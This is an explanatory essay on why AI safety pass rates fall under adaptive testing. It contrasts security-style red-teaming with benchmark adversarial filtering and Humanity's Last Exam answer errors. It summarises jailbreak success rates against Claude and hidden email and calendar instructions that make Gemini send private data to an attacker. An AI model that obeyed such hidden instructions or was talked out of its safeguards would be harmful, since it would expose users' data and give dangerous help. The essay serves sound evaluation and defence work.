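# What a Falling Pass Rate Under Adaptive Testing Does and Does Not Tell Us

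## What adaptive testing is and why the pass rate falls

In adaptive testing, earlier results decide which tests come next and often when testing stops. Evaluators of AI models use it to find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. The usual alternative is a static benchmark, which gives every model the same set of questions and reports the pass rate, the share of tests judged passed. In an adaptive test, the evaluator, or more often a second AI model, examines the failures in the last batch and writes more tests of that kind. The pass rate therefore tends to fall as testing continues, even though the model being tested has not changed.

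When a safety score falls from 97% to 60% under adaptive testing, the two scores are based on different questions. We can't tell from the two scores alone whether the system is more dangerous to users than it first looked or whether the search only found harder questions.

### The loop

In every adaptive test, a test generator, which can be a person, program or model, writes or selects tests for a target model, the model being tested. The target model answers them, and a judge, which can be a person, rule or model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The generator then uses those decisions to write or select more tests.

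*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of this loop, developed at Microsoft Research. Each round begins with a summary of how many tests the target has taken and how many it has failed in each of 12 risk categories, such as hallucination or obedience to instructions hidden in a document. A selection rule picks a category and a strategy for probing it. The program looks for a related known case to use as a starting point, and the generator writes a new prompt. The target model answers, the judge marks the answer and rates how serious any failure is, and the program saves the record for the next round. The text experiments ran for 1,000 rounds each.

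Much of the feedback operates through the rule for choosing which category to test next. CART uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing a limited number of trials among options of unknown value. For a category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, the program draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, which lies near the observed failure rate and narrows as results accumulate. It then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the target has failed 6 of 10 tests in one category and none of 10 in another. The second category will get the higher draw only about once in 500 attempts. For a category with no tests yet, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so it can still be chosen. The program explores the categories at first, then runs most of its tests where the target fails. CART limits this concentration by returning at intervals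 to known cases and by requiring each prompt to differ from recent ones in features such as setting, language or format. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that their results describe what the search finds, "not how often failures occur in real deployments".

Earlier work at DeepMind shows how much feedback can change the failure rate. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions to open conversations with a chatbot, while a classifier judged the replies. Without feedback, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies, with a penalty for departing from its earlier way of writing. In the run with the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. The chatbot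 had not changed, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

An adaptive search can find failures using ordinary questions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meeting transcripts, using only questions that a participant might naturally ask. An answer failed if it scored 3 or less out of 5 for faithfulness to the transcript or for completeness. When the program chose at random which kind of reasoning to test, 2.9% of answers failed. When a model wrote all 200 questions at once, without feedback, 4.5% failed. With the full adaptive search, 7.1% failed. The adaptive and random searches found about the same number of failures in the first round, but by the fifteenth the adaptive search had found 3.5 times as many. This is what we would expect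 if the difference came from the feedback rather than from better opening questions.

That is a drop in pass rate from 97.1% to 92.9%, much smaller than the chatbot's. How far a pass rate can fall depends on how tightly failures cluster and whether the generator can reach the cluster. If the worst region it can reach has a failure rate of 10%, concentrating tests there cannot push the pass rate below 90%.

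### Filtering, generating and altering

Adaptive tests take three forms, and the pass rate falls for a somewhat different reason in each.

An evaluator can filter a fixed pool of questions, keeping those that earlier models failed. This selection may happen only once. OpenAI used a similar method for the safety tests in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is the document that accompanies a model's release). Its older tests had become too easy to show progress, so it built a new set around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI states in the card that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and it again described the tests as deliberately difficult in an August 2026 update.

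The meeting-assistant study suggests how much filtering alone can raise a failure rate. During the search, GPT-5.2-chat failed 5.2% of the questions it was asked across 20 transcripts. Khairy and colleagues then collected the 1,047 questions that at least one of three assistants had failed and gave them to the same model, which failed 32.4% of them. The score falls when the evaluator selects for failure, but choosing from a pool does not have to lower it. Some methods pick questions for how much they reveal about a model's overall level, and Khairy and colleagues cite one that needs roughly 90% fewer questions for a comparably accurate result.

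Generating new tests, as in CART and the chatbot study, removes the limit that a pool imposes. The generator can find weaknesses that no benchmark author thought of, but it can also produce questions that no user would ask. Because a new question has no established answer, the results depend heavily on the judge, whose mistakes may count as failures of the target.

The remaining form starts from a given input and alters it until the target fails. Perez and colleagues describe a large earlier literature that does this to text classifiers, sometimes by changing only one character. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) distinguish such methods from open-ended generation in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*. If the alteration follows strict rules, such as reformatting a question or adding a constraint, the correct answer is still known and the evaluator does not need a judge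 model. Attackers who try to talk a model out of its safety rules ("jailbreaking") also alter an input until the model fails. PAIR, a widely used method from 2023, uses one model to rewrite a single prompt repeatedly based on the target's replies.

When an attacker can alter an input, the input fails if any version of it fails, so the pass rate also depends on how many versions the attacker tries. If each version had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 37% of inputs would still pass after 100 versions, and fewer than 1% would after 500. A pass rate from such a test therefore means little without the number of attempts.

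### One loop in detail: task elicitation

Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, built a loop that mainly generates new tests. The target model first answers questions from an existing benchmark, and the program records its answers, marks and written reasoning. A second model, the "profiler", reads a selection of right and wrong answers, proposes a possible weakness and writes a new question to probe it. Filters remove questions that are too easy, faulty or too similar to earlier ones, and the program keeps only those that the target gets wrong. It then groups the remaining questions under short descriptions of weaknesses, which the team calls tasks. One such weakness was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties progress in quantum computing too closely to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. A run uses about a million input tokens (word fragments) to produce around 50 successful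 questions.

The forecasting experiment shows the design most clearly. Nobody can yet mark a forecast about 2030 as right or wrong, so the team tested whether forecasts agree with one another. The target gives a probability *a* for event A, a probability *b* for event B if A happens, and a probability *c* for both together. Probability theory requires that *ab* = *c*. The score for a violation is

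*v* = |*ab* − *c*| / √(*D* + β), where *D* = *ab*[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)] + *c*(1 − *c*)

and β is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. A model that answers 50%, 50% and then 45%, where consistency demands 25%, scores about 0.33 if β is negligible.

The run began with 100 questions of this type. The team gave the profiler the 10 on which the target was least consistent. The profiler looked for patterns in the faulty reasoning and wrote new questions on topics likely to cause the same trouble. The target answered each question five times to make the estimate less noisy. The profiler then used the results to explore topics close to those on which the target had done badly. The loop stopped when it had 30 questions with scores above 0.30. The profiler then wrote 30 more questions like those, for a set of about 60.

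This procedure is biased towards failure both in how it starts and in when it stops. Only the worst tenth of the opening questions goes forward, and any run that finishes will have found 30 violations, whatever the target model is like. We therefore can't learn anything about the target from the count of 30, though we could learn something from how many questions the profiler had to try to reach it.

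The scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the questions. GPT-4o had an average violation of 0.33 when the profiler was Llama-3.1-70B and 0.62 when it was DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. With Llama-3.1-70B as the target, the two figures were 0.37 and 0.71. The targets were unchanged, so GPT-4o's score of 0.62 reflects both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

The team also tested jailbreaking on 50 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Its method got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards 32% of the time after the attacking model had seen examples of earlier successful attacks, compared with 12% for PAIR, another adaptive method. Neither percentage is the rate at which Claude gave harmful help to the public. Brown and colleagues say it is "not obvious how to interpret scores from adaptive evaluations", and they offer their written descriptions of weaknesses partly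 as a remedy.

In their forecasting run, questions about sports and about politics and economics took up a smaller share of the tests as the search went on, while the share about technology and AI stayed high. Such a shift in the mix of questions is enough to make the pass rate fall.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant receives three types of request. Type A makes up 90% of requests and has a failure rate of 0.1%. Type B makes up 9.9% and has a failure rate of 2%. Type C makes up 0.1% and has a failure rate of 60%. This mix of requests is the assistant's deployment distribution, meaning the inputs a system receives in use, each weighted by how often it occurs.

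| Request type | Share of real use | Failure rate | Failures per day at 10 million requests | Share of adaptive tests, late in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 5% |
| B | 9.9% | 2% | 19,800 | 5% |
| C | 0.1% | 60% | 6,000 | 90% |

The overall failure rate is the average of the three types' failure rates, weighted by each type's share of the tests. If an evaluator draws tests in the same proportions as real use, the weighted rates add up to 0.09% + 0.198% + 0.06%, or about 0.35%, so the assistant passes about 99.65% of its tests.

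Suppose a generator searching for failures begins by trying the three types equally often. The pass rate is already down to 79%. Because C fails most, the generator shifts more of its tests there. With half the tests on C and a quarter on each of the others, 69% pass. With 5% on A, 5% on B and 90% on C, about 46% pass. The failure rate for each type has stayed the same throughout, although a plot of the pass rate over time would look as if the system were getting much worse. An evaluator who knew both sets of shares could reverse the weighting and recover the 99.65%, but these figures are seldom available when a generator writes its own prompts.

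The adaptive tests also poorly reflect where failures occur in practice. At 10 million requests a day, C causes 6,000 failures, while B, which the generator had almost stopped testing, causes 19,800. If every failure is equally harmful, the search has put nine-tenths of its effort into the smallest of the three problems. But if C is a request for help with a weapon, one failure there might do more harm than all of B's failures.

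Now suppose that C never occurs in use, perhaps because it is a string of odd symbols that only a program would produce, and that its 0.1% of traffic goes to A instead. C is now out-of-distribution, which means that it has little or no weight in the deployment distribution, and it contributes none of the harm. In testing, however, the assistant still fails on C 60% of the time, the generator still moves its effort to C, and the pass rate still falls to 46% along the same path. An assistant with 6,000 real failures a day from C and an assistant with none produce identical curves, so the curve alone cannot distinguish a real risk from an artificial edge case.

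How much this matters depends on the claim. An average-case claim is about how often a system fails over its deployment distribution, and the 46% is almost no evidence of that rate. A worst-case claim is about the worst result that any input in a stated set can produce. If the set includes C, one confirmed failure on C refutes the claim that the assistant never fails on that set, however rarely users send C or however long the generator took to find it.

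People interpret a falling pass rate in three ways. The first is that the model always had these weaknesses and ordinary testing was too shallow to find them. The second is that the search itself creates the failures, because a generator rewarded for finding failures will drift towards strange inputs and doubtful verdicts that have little to do with actual use. The third is that the curve describes how quickly the search finds failures in this target with this generator and budget.

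## The case that the search exposes real weakness

Security researchers have often seen a system's good test score fall sharply once somebody tried harder to break it. They conclude that the first score was too high.

The argument is strongest when somebody wants the system to fail. The assistant in the earlier example fails on 60% of type C requests, which users hardly ever send. An attacker who learns about type C can send only those requests, so their rarity in ordinary use gives little protection.

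*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) extends the argument to systems that face no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion runs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A search aimed at failures is more likely to find one. If a powerful adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, we have good reason to think that chance events will not either.

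### Why the lowest score counts

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, usually limits how far each pixel may change. The worst-case accuracy on a set of images is the share the classifier still labels correctly under every permitted alteration.

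Nobody can try every alteration, so evaluators run attacks, each of which gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If an attack fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images, worst-case accuracy is at most 60%. It may be lower, because a better attack could fool the classifier on more.

Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images and another succeeds on 35, including 20 that the first attack had already broken. The classifier scores 60% and 65% against the separate attacks, but only 45% against both together, because 55 images fail under at least one. The evaluator counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, so adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. Carlini and colleagues say that if later work cuts a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, "The original result is wrong" and researchers should quote only the 80%.

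The bound applies only within the stated threat model. An attack that changes pixels by more than the developers allowed may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute their claim.

This argument also requires a fixed set of inputs. When a generator writes new questions, as in CART, the pass rate covers only those questions. It can rise as well as fall, and it does not bound accuracy on any other set. The security reading then rests on the weaker fact that the list of confirmed failures can only grow.

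### How adaptive attacks became the norm

By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples and reported good results against standard attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine of these defences, all from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence withstood an attacker with full access to the model.

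Seven of the nine defences had the same flaw. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error. The seven made the gradient useless or very hard to calculate, which stalled these attacks, but the harmful alterations still existed. Using attacks fitted to each defence, the team defeated six completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set. The table gives four of the results.

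| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding pixel values, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Transforming images, for example by rebuilding them from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |

The rows used different image sets and limits, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

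The other two defences both trained the classifier on attacked images, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that either paper claimed. One of them kept an accuracy of 47%. This counts against the suspicion that a determined attacker can make any model look equally bad. Adding the pixel encoding to this kind of training had appeared to raise accuracy to 80%, but under the new attacks it lowered accuracy to 30%, so a developer relying on the original figures would have chosen the worse system.

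In 2017 hardly any developers tested their defences against attacks designed to break those particular defences. About a third did so in 2018, and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 of the newer defences, taken from three leading conferences, and got past every one. Under attack, most were no more accurate than a model with no defence. The researchers chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field, but they chose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out.

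Almost all of the 13 defences had already passed some form of adaptive test. Their developers had commonly reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They wrote before language models could write and revise tests as they do now. Still, their experience suggests caution about a high pass rate from an automated search, since the search may not have suited the model.

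### Language models that passed fixed tests

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether instructions hidden in an email or a calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such instructions. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts, containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

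The team then let three attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The most successful had a success rate of 94.6% in the calendar test and 53.6% in the email test, compared with 100% and 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. Averaged over the three methods and both tests, the success rate fell by about 47 percentage points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5. The training had helped, but by less than the 74-point fall on the fixed set suggested. The comparison is inexact because the fixed set covered other tools. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They tested the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

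Each of these adaptive percentages comes from testing one hidden message on conversations that the search had not used, so the 94.6% is not the result of retrying against each user until something worked. An attacker could search once and send the same message to many people, which is why the team treats such messages as the most worrying case.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences against hidden instructions. For each defence, it took the highest success rate among the attacks of each kind. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these rates was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model the rise was 11.5 points, for an average rise of 15.8 points across the two models. Some defences that looked safest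 against fixed attacks did badly against adaptive ones. For PIGuard, a filter that screens the text a model retrieves, the rate on the Qwen model rose from 5.7% to 50%.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, selected because the undefended model was already vulnerable there. The undefended Qwen model gives some idea of the size of this effect. With the same change of cases and attacks, its highest attack success rate rose from 46.2% to 57.5%, much less than PIGuard's. He and colleagues also report that their own defence kept every adaptive attack below 10%, with at most three failures in 40 cases on the Qwen model. That result needs independent testing, because earlier defences passed their developers' tests and later failed.

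CART gives a broader comparison because it covers many kinds of risk and doesn't require the target to have any special defence. Zhang and colleagues tested the language model Kimi K2.6, using seven other models as both test generators and judges in all 49 pairings. The judges recorded failure rates of 0% to 5.5% on the fixed prompts and 8.1% to 77% in the adaptive runs. In separate tests of models using simulated tools, the fixed prompts found almost no failures in any target, while the adaptive search found many.

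The choice of generator accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 results, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings or from chance, which the experiment cannot separate because it ran each pairing once. The average failure rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did. A security researcher would say that the weaker generator left more of Kimi's failures undiscovered. That is a reasonable reading of the list of failures, but not of the percentages, because each generator wrote its own questions. If the judges were right, the runs show that Kimi had failures the fixed prompts missed, but not that it was 77% unsafe.

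CART did not make every score worse. In a comparison using standard collections of harmful requests, Kimi's average risk score for following instructions was 0.17 out of 5 under CART and 0.52 under the fixed prompts. The comparison is loose because the two sets of questions differed, but it is a reason for evaluators to keep their fixed tests when they add an adaptive search.

### Reading the curves

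Researchers who attack image classifiers rarely trust a single accuracy figure. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting results against attack effort, usually the number of steps the attack takes, and against how far the attack may alter each image. The curves help reveal a faulty attack, which would otherwise make a weak model look strong.

Giving an attack more steps should not raise the classifier's accuracy. If accuracy is higher under a long attack than under a single step, the long attack is probably stuck. Permitting larger changes to the image should not raise accuracy either, since the attacker can still use any of the smaller ones. With unlimited change, accuracy must fall to zero, because the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. Even if each pixel can move by only half of its full range, the attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier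 can then do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off at 30% however much change the evaluator permits, the attack has failed, and the 30% is not evidence of a good defence.

An attacker with full access to a model should also do at least as well as one without it. The developers' own results for the pixel-encoding defence broke this rule. Their full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, but images prepared on a different model lowered it to 67%. Readers could therefore have seen that 80% was not the worst case before anyone built a better attack.

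The Gemini evaluation contains a similar warning. Shi and colleagues tried fixed and adaptive versions of three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0. The adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model safe. An evaluator should keep whichever result is worse for the defence.

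A plateau, where extra effort stops producing failures, is the hardest feature to interpret. Carlini and colleagues advise running an attack until its curve flattens, then doubling the number of steps to see whether any more images fail. Attacks with full access to the model generally level off within 100 or 1,000 steps on common image sets, though in one case researchers needed a million. Attacks without that access may need more than 100,000 queries.

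A plateau may mean that no permitted change would make the model misclassify the remaining images, or that such changes exist but this attack cannot find them. The strongest attack in the original evaluation of the random-resizing defence could not get accuracy below 32.8%, yet Athalye and colleagues later brought it to zero. To tell these cases apart, evaluators can try a different kind of attack. They can also run the same attack on a model they have deliberately weakened, to check that it finds the known flaw.

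CART's longer runs show how little we can sometimes conclude from a plateau in a language model's failure rate. When GPT-5.5 generated the tests for Kimi, the cumulative failure rate moved by no more than 1.5 points between the 225th and 285th tests, but it levelled off near 28% with one judge and 77% with another. Zhang and colleagues treat the flattening as a sign that the estimates had become stable, but a cumulative rate flattens partly because each new test counts for less. After 225 tests, the next 15 make up only a sixteenth of the total, so a search could still be finding new kinds of failure while the curve looks flat.

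The curve against permitted change is harder to draw for language than for images. A tiny change to each pixel leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog, whereas one added word can reverse the meaning of a question. Evaluators can count attempts, but they have no equally natural measure of how much a prompt has changed. The test of unlimited change also stops being useful for language, because a generator with complete freedom could ask unanswerable questions, and we would learn nothing about the model from a pass rate of zero on those.

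### Proving a limit from below

Attacks can only lower the estimate of worst-case accuracy. To find a limit it cannot fall below, called a certified lower bound, researchers must prove for individual images that no permitted change will fool the classifier.

In the earlier example, the model still classified 45 of 100 images correctly under both attacks. If researchers can prove that 38 of those are safe, worst-case accuracy lies between 38% and 45%, and seven images remain in doubt. If they can prove all 45 safe, worst-case accuracy is exactly 45%, and no future attack within the same limit can lower it.

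These proofs are hard to obtain. In 2019, most methods worked only on networks designed with the proof in mind, and checking even a modest ordinary network often took too much computation. Each proof also covers particular images, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a new one. In their 2025 account of Gemini, Shi and colleagues describe formal worst-case guarantees as limited to "small models in toy settings". Evaluators of large language models can therefore lower the estimate with attacks, but they have no proof of how far it could fall, and a better attack may still succeed after many have failed.

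### Failures without an attacker

The security reading also matters outside security because adaptive searches can find failures without hostile inputs. The meeting-assistant study by Khairy and colleagues involved no attacks. Their program discarded questions that the transcript could not answer, that sounded like an exam, or that invited speculation. The judge saw the transcript, the question and the answer, but not the reason for asking. Even under these restrictions, the adaptive search found more failures than the list of questions written in advance.

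Many of the failures would matter in an office. The three most common, which made up 60% of the total, were paraphrasing with too much confidence, giving numbers that the transcript did not support, and attributing a remark to the wrong speaker. The search found at least one failure in each of the 20 transcripts, even with the strongest of the three assistants.

The more capable assistants also failed less often. In separate searches, GPT-5.2-chat failed 5.2% of its questions, GPT-4.1 failed 10.1% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini failed 15.3%. Khairy and colleagues then gave the failed questions to five models, including two from other companies, and all five failed about 12% of them. We would not expect so much overlap if the search were finding only oddities of one model.

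Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes. In a validation set, 85% of the answers the judge marked as failures really were failures, and it caught 81% of the real failures. That set consisted largely of weak or deliberately damaged answers, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the marked failures during the search, where real failures are rarer. However, differences in strictness between judges would not explain the search's advantage over the prepared list, because the same judge marked both.

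Even with natural questions, the security reading makes no claim about frequency. It holds only that the failures were there before the search began.

Defenders of adaptive testing accept that frequency matters when deciding what to do. Carlini and colleagues say that the usual limits on pixel changes do not perfectly match real threats, which partly concedes the objection that the assumed attackers are unrealistic. They also allow that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, a defence may not be worth even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

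## The case that the search manufactures failures

Benchmark builders interpret a falling pass rate differently from security researchers because they want a score to measure an ability, such as reading or reasoning. A test made up of a model's own mistakes can't measure that, because the model will score zero however able it is. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that an evaluator could build such a test for any model that makes mistakes.

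Suppose that models A and B each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and that an evaluator makes a new test from the ten questions A got wrong. A scores 0% on the new test. B scores 100% if it answered all ten correctly the first time, and 60% if the two models share four mistakes. If the evaluator had used B's mistakes instead, B would have scored 0% and A would have scored 100% or 60%, even though the models did equally well on the original questions.

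Bowman and Dahl wrote about adversarial filtering, the practice of building a benchmark from questions that one or more models fail. By then language models had matched or passed human scores on several of the main English reading tests, yet experts could still find simple cases that the models got wrong. Choosing questions that models failed kept the tests difficult. Bowman and Dahl accepted that the old tests were no longer useful, but argued that collecting failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a good test.

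Bowman and Dahl object that a new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer mistakes than the older model used as the filter, or just by making different ones, because the test leaves out the questions that would expose its own mistakes. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding all the text the older model was trained on. Bowman and Dahl also worry that the filter removes questions testing what the older model already does well, including skills the task requires, so a later model could lose one of those skills without its score falling.

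### Filtering four datasets with 18 models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They used AFLite, an existing program that removes the questions a given model would find easy.

The team first trained the filtering model briefly on the task, then used it to convert each question into a list of numbers, roughly a summary of what the model had picked up from the text. Next they trained many simple classifiers, each on a different random portion of the training questions, to predict the right answer from those numbers. This gives every question a predictability score:

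*p* = (number of classifiers that answered it correctly) / (number of classifiers that attempted it)

If 80 of 100 classifiers get a question right and the threshold is 75%, the program removes it. The program then repeats this on the remaining training questions, and stops when it finds too few easy ones in a round or the training set shrinks to a chosen size. Phang and colleagues adapted the method so that the classifiers never learned from the evaluation questions. In most cases the first round alone removed more than half of the evaluation set.

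They did this with 18 models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on four English datasets. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They used each model in turn as the filter, then tested fully trained versions of all 18 on the remaining questions.

On the full MNLI set, most of the models scored between 80% and 90%. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would have given about 33%. SNLI scores also fell almost to chance. Scores fell less on the common-sense tests, perhaps because the models had not yet mastered them and there were fewer easy questions to filter out.

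So an evaluator can lower a good model's score by 40 points or more by choosing which existing questions to count. However, stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models, including those not used in the filtering, so the filter was not just selecting one model's unusual mistakes. The exceptions were the weakest few models, which scored slightly higher on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger.

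The rankings are harder to defend, because the order of the models on MNLI and SNLI changed greatly with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that such changes may be expected when only very hard questions remain, since the models are then often guessing. Nearly all the scores lay between 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance, the better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

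Guessing cannot explain why the filtering model is penalized. A model tested on questions filtered by another copy of itself usually fell several places in the ranking, and no model rose. The team had trained the two copies separately, so the penalty came from something they shared through their common starting point. Filtering with one company's model and then comparing it with a competitor's would therefore give the competitor an advantage.

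Phang and colleagues advise evaluators to test many models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They suggest that filtering with several models might spread the penalty more fairly. Using several models would not solve another problem, which appeared with every filter they tried.

### Questions on which people disagree

Five people labelled each MNLI and SNLI evaluation question. The dataset builders kept questions on which at least three of them agreed, and used the majority label as the right answer. Phang and colleagues found that the five had largely agreed on the questions removed in the first round of filtering. Agreement was lower on the questions that survived, and lower still when the filtering model was stronger. Comparisons between models therefore came to depend on the questions people disagreed about most.

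Some of those labels are probably wrong, but disagreement does not always mean error. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American speakers would say no, although some regulators have said yes. If the annotators split three to two on a question, a model that gives the minority answer fails, even though that answer is reasonable. Other questions may have a clear answer that careless people miss. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the surviving questions were ambiguous, mislabelled or just difficult.

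They do not conclude that evaluators should discard such questions. An evaluator could instead collect more labels and ask the model to predict how people's answers divide. Adversarial benchmarks normally measure accuracy against a single official answer, which is the wrong measure for these questions.

### People writing questions against a model

Benchmark builders can also ask people to write new questions while a model answers them, and keep the ones it gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a well-known dataset built this way. Its builders anticipated the objection about labels by asking annotators for examples that the model would misclassify but another person would get right, and they had the answers checked. They found that ordinary annotators were very inventive at finding weaknesses, and that training on the new examples also improved results on older tests.

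Phang and colleagues tested a range of models on the dataset's three rounds of questions. About half performed at chance on the first round. On the second and third, most performed at chance, and only the largest models of one family, DeBERTa, did clearly better. RoBERTa-Large, the model that annotators had tried to fool in those two rounds, scored well below chance.

Such a score can't measure how much RoBERTa-Large understands, since the model did well on ordinary questions of the same type. The score does show that the annotators had found patterns that consistently misled the model. Results on AdversarialQA, a reading test that other researchers built in a similar way, were more favorable to the method. Every model scored lower on it than on ordinary questions, but the stronger models still did relatively better. Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about the method because there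 were so few datasets of this kind.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent benchmark of this type is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from questions from experts. One question is about translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another is about the tendons that a small hummingbird bone supports (University of Sydney, 2026).

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted each question to several leading models before any human reviewer saw it. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if all the models failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Expert reviewers then helped reduce these to the final 2,500.

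The first models tested scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". Models that had helped to filter the questions still scored above zero, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The team therefore warns against reading much into small gains near zero.

Experts trying to write questions the models couldn't answer succeeded in less than one in five attempts, which gives a very different impression of the models than the 2.7% does. That rate isn't a fair estimate of ability either, since contributors could revise a question and try again, and one correct answer from any of several models was often enough to reject it. But a reader who saw only the 2.7% wouldn't know how many questions the models had already answered correctly.

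Scores have since risen substantially. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result on the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. It scored 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions. In late October, the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed the full exam among its legacy tests and included a set called HLE-Diamond in the firm's main index.

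This rise is good evidence against the claim that a filtered test measures nothing. A new model that was no better than the old ones would still score somewhat higher, because it would make different mistakes. That could explain the first few points, but hardly a climb past 50%. Some of the improvement might come from training on the questions, most of which are public. Even so, the exam seems to have tracked real growth in ability, although the initial scores were artificially low.

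### Errors in the answer key

Selecting questions that a model fails also picks up the question writers' mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer fails, and the filter keeps the question.

Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the 190 they miss survive the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive too, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the question's author to be marked correct. The filter therefore raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Unless somebody checks the answers carefully, better models make this problem worse. With models that answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, more than half of the surviving questions would be faulty.

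Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for research, examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own software and outside experts. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail. One of its examples asked what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and it may not be a gas.

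Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews, which estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted every question to which even one expert objected. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Phan and colleagues argue that this much disagreement is normal in tests at this level, since specialists often disagree about difficult medical questions too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the official answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam are wrong or physically impossible. If 18% of all the official answers were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 82%.

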